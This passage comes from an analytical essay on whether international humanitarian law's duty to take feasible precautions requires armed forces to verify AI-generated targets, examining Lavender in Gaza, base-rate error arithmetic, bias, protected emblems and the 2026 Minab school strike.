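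Vestner's threshold gives the least protection here. An hour of watching has only a five per cent chance of preventing harm, so a force short of drones might classify it as unfeasible. But if the force skipped that hour before each of 200 similar strikes, it would destroy about ten homes that watching would have spared. Applying the threshold to each strike separately leaves out this accumulated harm.

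Wolf's approach does have an advantage over the stricter one, because it gives planners a point at which to stop checking. After watching for an hour, they could watch for a second, then a third. If they must do whatever is practically possible, it is hard to say when they may stop before reaching certainty, which the delegates declined to require. Under Wolf's test, they stop when another hour would reveal too little to justify the delay. The weakness is that lives and delay have no common unit, and the attacker does the weighing. The test is most useful for choosing among slow or difficult checks. When a check is quick and easy and the strike can wait, the planners have little to weigh and should carry out the check.

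### Software that a force already owns

The argument for a duty to use AI follows from the word "everything". If a force has a program that finds civilians its analysts miss, and can easily run it before a strike, running it is feasible and failing to run it breaches the duty. Quéguiner reasoned in much the same way about precision weapons. The duty to consult available information also supports the argument. The ICRC (2023) says those responsible for attacks must base their decisions on information from all sources available to them at the time. A working program is one such source.

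Some of this software is fairly simple. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from Palantir, a US data-analysis company, that searches the area around a proposed target for listed sites. It always checks the global No Strike List, which records certain civilian facilities. Users set the radius, add other lists and decide how many times to run the check. Vestner also treats US collateral damage software as a means of precaution. One such program estimates the number of non-combatants and can predict an area's demographic characteristics from the types of vehicles there.

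Even if an armed force owns such a program, using it is a feasible precaution only if it improves the detection of civilians in the conditions of the planned attack. The data behind the No Strike List can be out of date, so a search may miss a clinic that opened last month. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects more broadly that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states put safeguards in place.

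That objection is strongest against software that proposes targets. It is weaker against a program that can only prompt a second look or stop an attack, because a false alarm may delay the attacker or make it lose a lawful target, but does not kill a civilian. This holds only if operators don't treat the absence of an alarm as clearance. If they do, everyone will believe a house is empty when the program has missed the family inside, and the force may be worse off than if its analysts had kept looking. The duty is to use the program as an additional source, and a commander with good evidence of civilians must act on that evidence whatever the program shows.

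### Software that a force could buy

In Quéguiner's view, an army need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. The same applies to software, since a commander can only use programs the army has. Algeria's declaration supports this view by tying feasibility to available means, and the claims commissioners in the Mekele case accepted on similar grounds that Eritrea had to use inexperienced crews.

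A government, however, can plan years ahead. The ICTY committee expected commanders to have an effective intelligence system, which takes money as well as care. Sari cites a broader argument by the lawyer Kimberley Trapp, who argued in 2013 that states have a duty to develop the information-gathering capabilities they need, in proportion to their resources. Without a duty of this kind, a state could limit its obligations by refusing to buy anything that would show it where civilians are.

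The text of Article 57 gives Trapp's argument limited support. The people it addresses seldom set defence budgets, and the British, Canadian, German and Spanish definitions of "feasible" do not mention procurement. Judges would find it hard to decide whether a ministry should have bought detection software instead of armoured ambulances. A general duty to buy is therefore difficult to establish, though a state that never tried to build a working intelligence system would have a weak legal defence.

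Richer forces must do more in practice, whether or not Trapp is right. The rule is the same for everyone, but a force with drones over every district can check far more before it fires than a militia with binoculars. This does not clearly penalise a state for investing in care, because the law requires it only to use what it has, and the same wealth usually lets it carry out many more attacks.

The case for a duty to buy is strongest when a force has spent heavily on software that finds targets and little on the means to check them. Such a force can hardly claim that it could not afford more checking, since its own spending choices created the shortage.

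### A faster tool that makes more mistakes

Wolf treats the choice between human analysts and AI-supported work as one of several stages at which attackers must take precautions. If analysts working without AI wrongly mark fewer civilians as targets, keeping them is a possible precaution, but the force must then employ more analysts or process fewer targets. Wolf does not say that the force must always keep them, because that depends on whether it is feasible.

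Comparing error rates alone can mislead. Suppose analysts propose ten targets a day and five per cent are wrong, while a program proposes 100 a day and ten per cent are wrong. The program's error rate is twice as high, but it makes ten mistakes a day, while the analysts make one every two days. It also finds 90 real targets a day, compared with their nine or ten. On Wolf's reading, the force must weigh about 80 extra lawful targets a day against nine or ten extra mistakes. On the stricter reading, it should keep the analysts if they can practicably do the work. On a more deferential reading, it might be allowed to use the program if the extra targets mattered enough.

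None of these readings can permit an indiscriminate attack, whatever its military benefit. Wolf notes that using a method may amount to such an attack if it produces an extremely high rate of false positives and its human operators don't correct them.

Below that limit, the existing error rate affects how much improvement the law requires. In Wolf's example, a force could halve a program's errors by accepting some delay and more computing time. This removes one mistake in every ten proposals if two in ten are wrong, but only one in every 200 if one in 100 is wrong. The law might therefore require the delay for the first program but not for the second.

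A force can also combine the two methods by letting the program propose targets and having analysts check each one. It may resist doing so because the checks give up much of the program's speed. But a force that still employs the analysts will find it hard to argue that using them was not practically possible. Wolf also cautions that AI is not inherently less accurate than people. If good tests show that the program makes fewer mistakes in the relevant conditions, the force has a reason to use it even when speed doesn't matter.

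### Urgency that the enemy imposes and urgency that the attacker chooses

The enemy's movements sometimes determine how much time a commander has to check a target. Suppose a rocket launcher has just fired and its crew will drive away within minutes. An hour's surveillance is not feasible, but the commander must still use the minutes available, perhaps by studying live video or calling troops nearby. Urgency can excuse a missing check, but it does not make suspicion a sufficient basis for an attack. If the commander has only a vague report of a truck on that road, he or she must let the truck leave.

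In a planned campaign, the attacker chooses when to begin and how many targets to strike each day. Human Rights Watch gives two recent examples of forces using AI to work faster. In 2025 the British army took a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, to a NATO exercise in Estonia, where it was presented as able to cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours or days to minutes. In the US-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials attributed much of the campaign's pace and scale to AI-enabled targeting.

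Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on context but says it is "not infinitely elastic". If a force chooses a method of warfare that leaves too little time for verification, it cannot then use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take feasible precautions. Nobody disputes this if the precaution is still feasible when the commander decides. The disagreement is over when to judge feasibility. An officer with 90 seconds to approve a strike may have done everything possible in that time, even though the planners who set the limit had months to arrange something better.

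Article 57 gives good reasons to judge the planners too. It binds them as well as those who decide, and the choice of methods it covers includes the decision to work at a certain speed. The European Court reasoned similarly in *McCann* when it faulted the planners and not the soldiers who fired, although it applied human-rights law.

Military planners can reasonably reply that speed can save lives and that delay can forfeit a lawful advantage. If an attacker destroys most of an enemy's missile launchers in the first hours, those launchers cannot fire on the attacker's cities or troops. If the attacker pauses to review each launcher again, the enemy may hide the rest. A slower campaign may also prolong the war and cause more civilian deaths in total. Wolf counts delay and lost targets among the military disadvantages that a force may consider, and the British and French declarations refer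 expressly to the safety of troops. The exception to the duty to warn also makes some allowance for surprise. A rule that gave no weight to the disadvantages of slowing down would be hard to reconcile with the definition of "feasible".

This reply justifies speed only where speed achieves something. A mobile launcher may escape if the force waits, but a bridge or a long-established headquarters will usually still be there tomorrow. A force that strikes both the launcher and the headquarters on the first night cannot use the launcher's urgency to explain why nobody checked the headquarters. It may have another reason to hit the headquarters early, such as disrupting the enemy's response, but then it should be able to say why that required skipping the check. Often it could have checked fixed targets before the campaign began, or assigned more analysts to them without delaying the strikes.

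## What must be checked when software proposes a target?

An attacker with time to check a target also needs to know which mistakes to look for. When a program proposes someone as a target, the analyst reviewing the proposal sees the result of several earlier decisions, any of which could have put a civilian on the list. People may have made some of these decisions months earlier, when they defined who counts as a fighter or chose the program's training data. Wolf divides the process into stages and argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at each one. Otherwise an army could carefully establish that a factory is a lawful target, then bomb a civilian factory that resembles it because the pilots had orders to fly too high to tell the two apart.

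### From a category of people to one person at an address

The army first decides whom it may lawfully attack, a step Wolf calls legal qualification. It can decide this for one person or for a class, such as all active members of an armed group who have not surrendered or been put out of action by wounds. If the class wrongly includes civilians, later checks are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because they compare each person with the wrong definition. As a precaution, lawyers should define the class narrowly and test it against the law.

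Wolf sees no sign that armed forces use AI to make this decision, and concludes that AI in principle leaves this stage unchanged. That may be too optimistic, because a program learns what a fighter looks like from examples, and whoever labels those examples also applies a definition. If the lawyers approved attacks on a group's military wing but the examples labelled as fighters include clerks from a ministry the group runs, the program will also search for people who resemble those clerks. Someone therefore has to compare the labels with the legal definition.

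The army then chooses a method for sorting people into targets and non-targets. Soldiers can judge the people they meet, analysts can read files, or a program can propose targets for people to confirm. Each method has limits that care in a single case cannot remove, so the precaution is to choose, where feasible, the method that wrongly marks the fewest civilians. Next, the army or its program selects the features that will mark someone as a likely fighter. The main danger is selecting a feature that many civilians share.

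During classification, the program applies those features to its data, and a human reviewer confirms or rejects the result. A software fault can flag someone who doesn't have the features, so engineers must test for faults and fix them. Wolf says the reviewer can catch errors by looking at some of the data the program used and asking whether the proposal seems plausible, or by checking a fact the program has not used. Retracing the whole calculation is unrealistic when it combines many features. Checking a new fact is usually better, because a reviewer who reads the same misleading data may well repeat the program's mistake.

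Finally, the army has to identify and locate the person. Existing targeting procedures seldom separate this step from classification, because a soldier who sees an enemy uniform doesn't need a name, and a team hunting a known commander already knows he is a fighter. When a program picks names from a database, both steps are necessary and either can fail. Identification failed in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The precaution is to confirm the target's identity and location shortly before the strike, using a source other than the one that produced the name.

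### Signs that someone is a fighter

Some features make a person a lawful target. In one of Wolf's examples, the law allows an attack on certain people because they are transporting munitions for an armed group. A program that could detect this would detect the same fact the lawyers relied on. It might still misclassify a crate of tools as a crate of shells, but sharper images or more computing time could reduce that error.

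Most features are only proxies, which tend to accompany lawful-target status without creating it. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are targets by belonging to the enemy's forces, whatever they are wearing. In a war between regular armies, though, uniforms and membership go together so reliably that the difference hardly matters. Fighters who dress like civilians give no such reliable sign, so a program has to combine many weak ones. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten features in a set has a 90 per cent probability of being a target. With nine, the probability may be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing, and with eight it may be 70 per cent. A feature can also sharply lower the probability. If the group has no known female fighters, learning that the person is a woman might cut it to 0.1 per cent.

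A proxy is useful only while it correlates with what it stands for, and war can destroy that correlation. Human Rights Watch (2024) draws some likely features from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, including belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. In peacetime, perhaps few civilians move house and change phones several times a year. But in October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and after such an order frequent moves are very weak evidence that someone is a fighter. A program that still relied on them could raise a family's score because the family had followed the evacuation order. The precaution is to measure the correlation again whenever conditions change and to drop features that no longer separate fighters from civilians.

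### A list for a city of a million

Suppose a city has 1,000,000 residents, of whom 10,000 are fighters. A program scores every resident and flags 90 per cent of the fighters and one per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 9,000 fighters and 9,900 of the 990,000 civilians, so 52 per cent of the 18,900 people on its list are civilians.

The list contains more false positives than fighters because civilians outnumber fighters in the city by 99 to one. Anyone on the list is therefore more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, so being on it cannot displace the presumption of civilian status.

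If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors and never reject a real fighter, they still approve 1,980 civilians along with the 9,000 fighters. Civilians then make up 18 per cent of the approved targets, not counting people nearby. The treaty doesn't state how sure an attacker must be, but a force that knew this figure would struggle to claim reasonable certainty about a target merely because the target had passed review.

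An army needs to know what share of this program's proposals will be wrong. Overall accuracy is close to useless here. A developer could truthfully describe the program as almost 99 per cent accurate, since it classifies 989,100 of the million residents correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would score slightly higher.

That share depends on the mix of people as well as on the program. If the developer tests it on 1,000 known fighters and 1,000 known civilians, it will flag 900 fighters and ten civilians, and about one per cent of its proposals will be wrong. In the city, 52 per cent of the same program's proposals are wrong. Before using it, the army needs to know how often it misses fighters, how often it wrongly flags civilians, and roughly how many fighters are in the area. The army must redo the calculation as the war goes on. If half the fighters leave the city, the program will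 flag 4,500 fighters but still 9,900 civilians, and 69 per cent of its proposals will be wrong.

Very low error rates are hard to measure. For civilians to make up only one in ten people on the list without any reviewers, the program would have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 1,000. A test on 1,000 confirmed civilians could not establish this, because even a perfect result would be compatible with a true rate of about three in 1,000. At that rate, the program would flag nearly 3,000 civilians in the city, and they would make up a quarter of the list. The army also has to test the reviewers, for instance by adding the files of known civilians to their queue and counting how many they reject.

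### Moving the threshold

Someone must also choose the score above which the program proposes a person as a target. In Wolf's example, a person who shows every feature has a 99 per cent probability of being a fighter, but a threshold that requires every feature misses half of all fighters. A lower threshold finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. Wolf treats a higher threshold as a possible precaution, which a commander must weigh against the fighters it would miss.

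The average error rate is a poor guide to choosing the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting in the imaginary city would flag 5,000 fighters and 500 civilians, so 9 per cent of the people on the list are civilians. Lowering the threshold to the original setting adds 4,000 fighters and 9,400 civilians. Civilians make up 70 per cent of the people added, compared with 52 per cent of the whole list, so a commander who considers only the whole list will underestimate how many civilians the lower threshold adds.

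An error rate measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the error rate at another. Changing the threshold calls for a new test, even if the program stays the same.

### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The fullest public account of such a system is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call into Israel's use of AI in its war in Gaza. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a program called Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. They said anyone above a threshold became a potential target, and that the list of potential targets held 37,000 people at its peak.

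About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen names from the list by hand and found that Lavender had been right about affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. From then on, officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For alleged junior militants, one senior officer spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the target was male, which could be done by hearing a voice. An estimate of civilian deaths was still required, and the number allowed changed over time. The tracking program Where's Daddy? then alerted operators when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed the home.

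The reported ten per cent is the share of Lavender's list that was wrong, so it is comparable to the 52 per cent in the imaginary city, not the one per cent. Lavender did much better than the imaginary program on that measure, but ten per cent of 37,000 is still 3,700 people. A sample of several hundred can estimate such a share to within about three percentage points, if the staff judged each case correctly and the program did not change afterwards.

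Both conditions are open to doubt. The senior officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets they lowered the threshold for attack, which sometimes made targets of police and civil defence workers. The 90 per cent figure would not have applied to the names added this way. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a Hamas operative, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.

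The sample also would not have measured errors in finding people. The senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. Checking that the target is male would not rule out any of these men. Suppose that one name in ten is wrong, and that one in ten alerts for the remaining names follows the wrong person. Then 19 per cent of the strikes would be aimed at someone who was not a fighter.

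Human Rights Watch considers phone location data too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular place, and notes that power cuts and network damage made the data worse in Gaza. A camera with facial recognition could provide a second check, but Andersin warns in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that poor light, movement and awkward angles make false matches more likely. Even a correct match shows only who someone is, not whether they are a fighter or have surrendered.

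A fighter's family is usually at home with him, so attacking him there appears to maximise civilian harm, as Wolf observes. An army that had correctly identified a fighter would still have to consider whether it could attack him somewhere else.

### What the Israeli military says, and what remains disputed

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It called Lavender simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says nobody may treat a person as a target solely because he appears in the database. According to the statement, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides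 on each strike after assessing it individually.

The military's denial that any such tool predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. In a 2023 lecture, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 described a program that finds new suspects by comparing people with known militants. He said the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021, and that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people make the decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the program was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

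How Lavender learns is less certain. Human Rights Watch and *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) both infer that it uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the program some known militants and a large population that nobody has labelled. Andersin instead describes ordinary supervised learning from labelled examples. The difference affects testing because a pool of unlabelled people contains an unknown number of fighters, so the army could not use it to count false positives without first confirming who the civilians were.

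The most important dispute is over how carefully people checked the names. The IDF describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what they and their colleagues did, so the procedures may exist and officers may have ignored them. If the sources are right, the practice would have breached both the rules the IDF cites and the duty to verify, because hearing a man's voice doesn't show that he is a fighter.

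But the accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish how common the practice was, and they don't fully agree. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said that approval to rely on Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, but could not document when or where the military used any of these systems, or what other intelligence it combined with them.

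The new film *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, draws on 24 anonymous members of Israel's military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), present the testimony in *‘NAZA’* as proof that the killing of civilians was calculated. The larger number of witnesses makes it harder to dismiss the earlier account as the complaints of a few, but the film is not independent confirmation, because Abraham also wrote the original investigation. The dated thresholds, the results of the sample check and the time analysts spent on each file would settle much of the argument, but the IDF's two replies contain none of these.

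Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further, arguing that when an army produces targets by the thousand, examining attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about the overall result. The essay is a polemic that accuses the Israeli government of intending to kill on a mass scale, which a program's error rate could neither prove nor disprove. But its point about scale is sound. In the imaginary city, more than half the names on the list belong to civilians, and only someone who examines the whole list can discover this. An army that checks only individual files has therefore left out a feasible precaution.

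### Civilians whom the data misrepresent

An average error rate can also hide a much higher error rate for one group. Suppose 20,000 of the city's civilians are police officers, civil defence workers and aid staff. If the program wrongly flagged 4,000 of them and 5,900 of the other 970,000 civilians, its overall error rate would still be one per cent, but one in five of those workers would be on the list. A test has to report results separately for the groups most likely to resemble fighters.

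Bias of this kind often starts with an assumption about how the enemy behaves. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of a program that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign that someone is a fighter, in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Another program might treat any group of armed men as a target in a place where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. Wolf describes a program trained on data in which most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. If an army uses it where the civilians belong to the first group, the program may mistake their appearance or dress for a sign that they are fighters.

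Official labels can introduce bias as well. Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. Human Rights Watch warns that a targeting program trained with definitions of terrorism this broad would be more likely to select civilians, though it does not claim to know that the army trained one this way.

Bias can also cause an attacker to overlook civilians. Bruun and Bo point out that a program that detects people near a target may miss someone in a wheelchair if its training data contained few wheelchair users. Data on buildings may be out of date, which became an issue after the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

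To reduce bias, Bruun and Bo recommend using data that represent the people who live in the area. They acknowledge that an army can only get such data by collecting more information about those people. A force that had watched a city for years would have better data than one that had not, but only because it had intruded on everyone's privacy. Bruun and Bo also want several layers of human verification, since removing every bias is nearly impossible.

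Another remedy is to correct the program as its mistakes come to light. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, found no indication that Israel had a process for correcting the model while using it. Such a process depends on finding the mistakes. A reviewer's rejection of a target is useful evidence if the reviewer examined the file properly. A strike often provides no such evidence, because it may kill the person without revealing whether he was a fighter. An army that assumes everyone it targeted was a fighter would count the program's mistakes as correct identifications.

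### Protected emblems

The duty to verify includes checking whether a target has special protection, which the Geneva Conventions give to medical staff, hospitals and ambulances. These may display the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. The US Department of Defense does not specifically require targeting programs to recognise these emblems or aid workers, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, which calls this a breach of the duty of precaution. The article also says that the emblems appear to be missing from training data, or that military models treat them as background. It offers no test results to support this, so its argument about the missing requirement is stronger.

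Aid workers are especially likely to resemble fighters. They travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles. They distribute supplies from guarded compounds, communicate constantly and keep in touch with armed groups to avoid being attacked by mistake. A program trained to find armed groups could treat each of these habits as suspicious.

Ordinary activity can also mislead. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Observers had seen him load water jugs into his car and mistook them for explosives. After a family loaded water jugs into a car in November 2023, an Israeli missile hit it near the Lebanese border, killing a grandmother and three girls. Just Security suggests that programs trained to look for car bombs might have flagged both cars, but acknowledges that it is impossible to know how the attackers selected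 them. A sign of a threat from one war can mislead people or programs in another.

Just Security proposes a pass-or-fail test in which a program must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Testers could show the program ambulances and clinics in different light, from different angles and with the emblem partly hidden. A program that passed could still be unsafe around hospitals, because not everything that is protected displays the emblem. A clinic that has lost its flag keeps its protection, and many aid organisations use their own logos.

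An enemy may also illegally paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. The software should still detect the cross and send the image to a person who can look for evidence of misuse. Just Security also recommends that senior commanders certify, before they deploy a system, that someone has tested it against local conditions and the aid organisations working in the area.

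## What precaution was missed in the Minab school strike?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had learned of the war and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and US targeting data apparently still marked the building as military.

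The United States has never formally accepted responsibility. But according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. No other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike". Satellite images and the school's website show that the building had become a school. Almost everything known about why US forces struck it comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

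### The dead and the building

The best-supported death toll comes from Airwars, which identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and checked the names against independent sources. It gives a range of 157 to 168. Iranian officials at first reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media reported 168, most of them children, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the state media figure as 168 children and 14 adults. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, close to Airwars' count, with 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus among the dead.

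The school building had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between the school and the rest of the base between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and a play area to 2017 at the latest. Watchtowers disappeared, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. Reuters found that the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and a listing in a local business directory.

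The Post adds that the school may still have had some affiliation with the IRGC's navy. Such an affiliation alone would not make it a lawful target. In March the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, alleged that Iran was firing missiles from schools. When the Post asked about this, his office pointed to those remarks. UN investigators later found no evidence of military use at this school.

### How the old record survived

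The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets and assigns an agency to keep each entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this building's entry was probably either the DIA itself or Central Command's intelligence staff. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

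In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't connected to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry in the database. Bloomberg also reported the 2019 note, and one of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes. The reports may share sources, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

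People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA's data labelled the school a military target and that Central Command officers used that data to create the strike coordinates. One person told the Post that US intelligence had identified the building as a factory, but another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

Three sources told CNN that, before the strike, critical databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. They said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly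 Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The public still does not know what the warnings contained, how many targets carried one or who dismissed them.

Other checks were weak or missing. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays their account. US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

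### The review that nobody ordered

The US military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. According to Cohen's sources, analysts finished the first two within a week and established that US forces had hit the school. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced this stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of Cohen's sources said they could have. The investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. The official said the later delay was due to further examination of the failures, which went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

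The missing review matters for later attacks, though it would have come too late to save anyone at Minab. Central Command was still bombing Iran, and the sources said it let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. If an old entry and an unconnected note led to one wrong strike, other entries may have the same fault. Once a force knows this, checking for such entries is a feasible precaution before its next attack.

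In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump told Fox News that month that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Airwars, which last updated its record on 8 October, still lists the US position as "under investigation".

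### What part AI played

Maven, the Palantir system that US forces used with Claude in this campaign, suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Post. It could have proposed the school, but no public evidence shows that it did. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered AI as a possible cause but thought human error more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion that month. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the building were not already on a list.

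Bloomberg's account in September was less favourable to the software. Officials involved in the Pentagon review named overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Staff using Maven built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that such an automated check was feasible before the strike, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

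The March and September accounts can both be true. People may have put the building on the list years ago, and misplaced trust in Maven may then have removed a chance to take it off. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, is a much stronger claim.

Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, because Bloomberg describes a system that raised no flag, while CNN describes commanders who bypassed warnings. Perhaps the alerts only marked entries as old, and staff expected Maven to detect that newer images contradicted this entry. Records of what each user saw on screen would settle this, but the Pentagon has not released any.

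### Was another check feasible?

The duty to verify binds the United States as customary law. Infeasibility, the usual defence when a force has skipped a check, is a weak one here. The target was a fixed building, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war and, according to the Israeli military, had spent thousands of hours identifying targets. Checking was also an established procedure, since intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. That imagery would probably have identified the school, because the playground markings were visible from space.

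The best argument that rechecking the targets wasn't feasible is their number, since US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. But if each check took an hour, 25 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with the military's regional commands. Those analysts had other work and the full target list was longer, but planners could have started with old entries in built-up areas.

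If there really was no time to check the school building before the first wave, the planners could have left it out until someone had looked at a recent image of it. Reuters counted at least six other buildings in the military compound that were bombed, and US forces could have attacked those first. No official has explained what military advantage they would have lost by waiting.

### Who had to check

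Here the duty fell on the Central Command officers who prepared the target and the commanders who approved it. The New York Times reports that Central Command's officers are responsible for checking what they receive from the DIA. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The sailors who launched the missiles probably could not have known what stood at the coordinates.

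The DIA did not decide on the attack, but that does not help the United States as a state. If a court considered what the government knew, as the claims commissioners did in the Assab reservoir case, the analyst's 2019 note would count as part of that knowledge, even though it was in the wrong system.

### What a bypassed warning changes

A warning that intelligence is out of date means that nobody has checked the target recently, so displaying the warning does not fulfil the commander's duty to verify the target. The commander can respond by ordering a new check or dropping the target. Going ahead on old information may sometimes be reasonable, as with a runway, which seldom turns into something else, but the commander should then have a reason specific to that target, other than expediency.

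The warning also weakens the defence that others misinformed the commanders, which might otherwise have succeeded. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the ICTY committee excused the aircrew and senior leaders for that reason. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who approved the Minab strike had notice that their information might be wrong.

How much worse this makes their position depends on details that remain secret. If nearly every Iranian target carried the same alert, it gave staff little information about this building, and they may have grown used to dismissing it. The officer who approved the school would then be less to blame, but the planners would be more to blame, because they would have known that much of their list was unverified. If the alert appeared on only a few entries, or mentioned a new wall and entrances, ignoring it would look reckless.

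### Breach, crime and the American defence

Human Rights Watch gave its legal view in March, before the reports about bypassed warnings. In *Iran* (2026), its Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the reported findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The organisation argues that US forces clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. It says that whether anyone committed a war crime depends on whether they acted deliberately or recklessly, and it called for an investigation into what they knew or should have known.

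In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that it was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by a strike on the base. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission considered the failure to update the database and confirm the target more than negligence because the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

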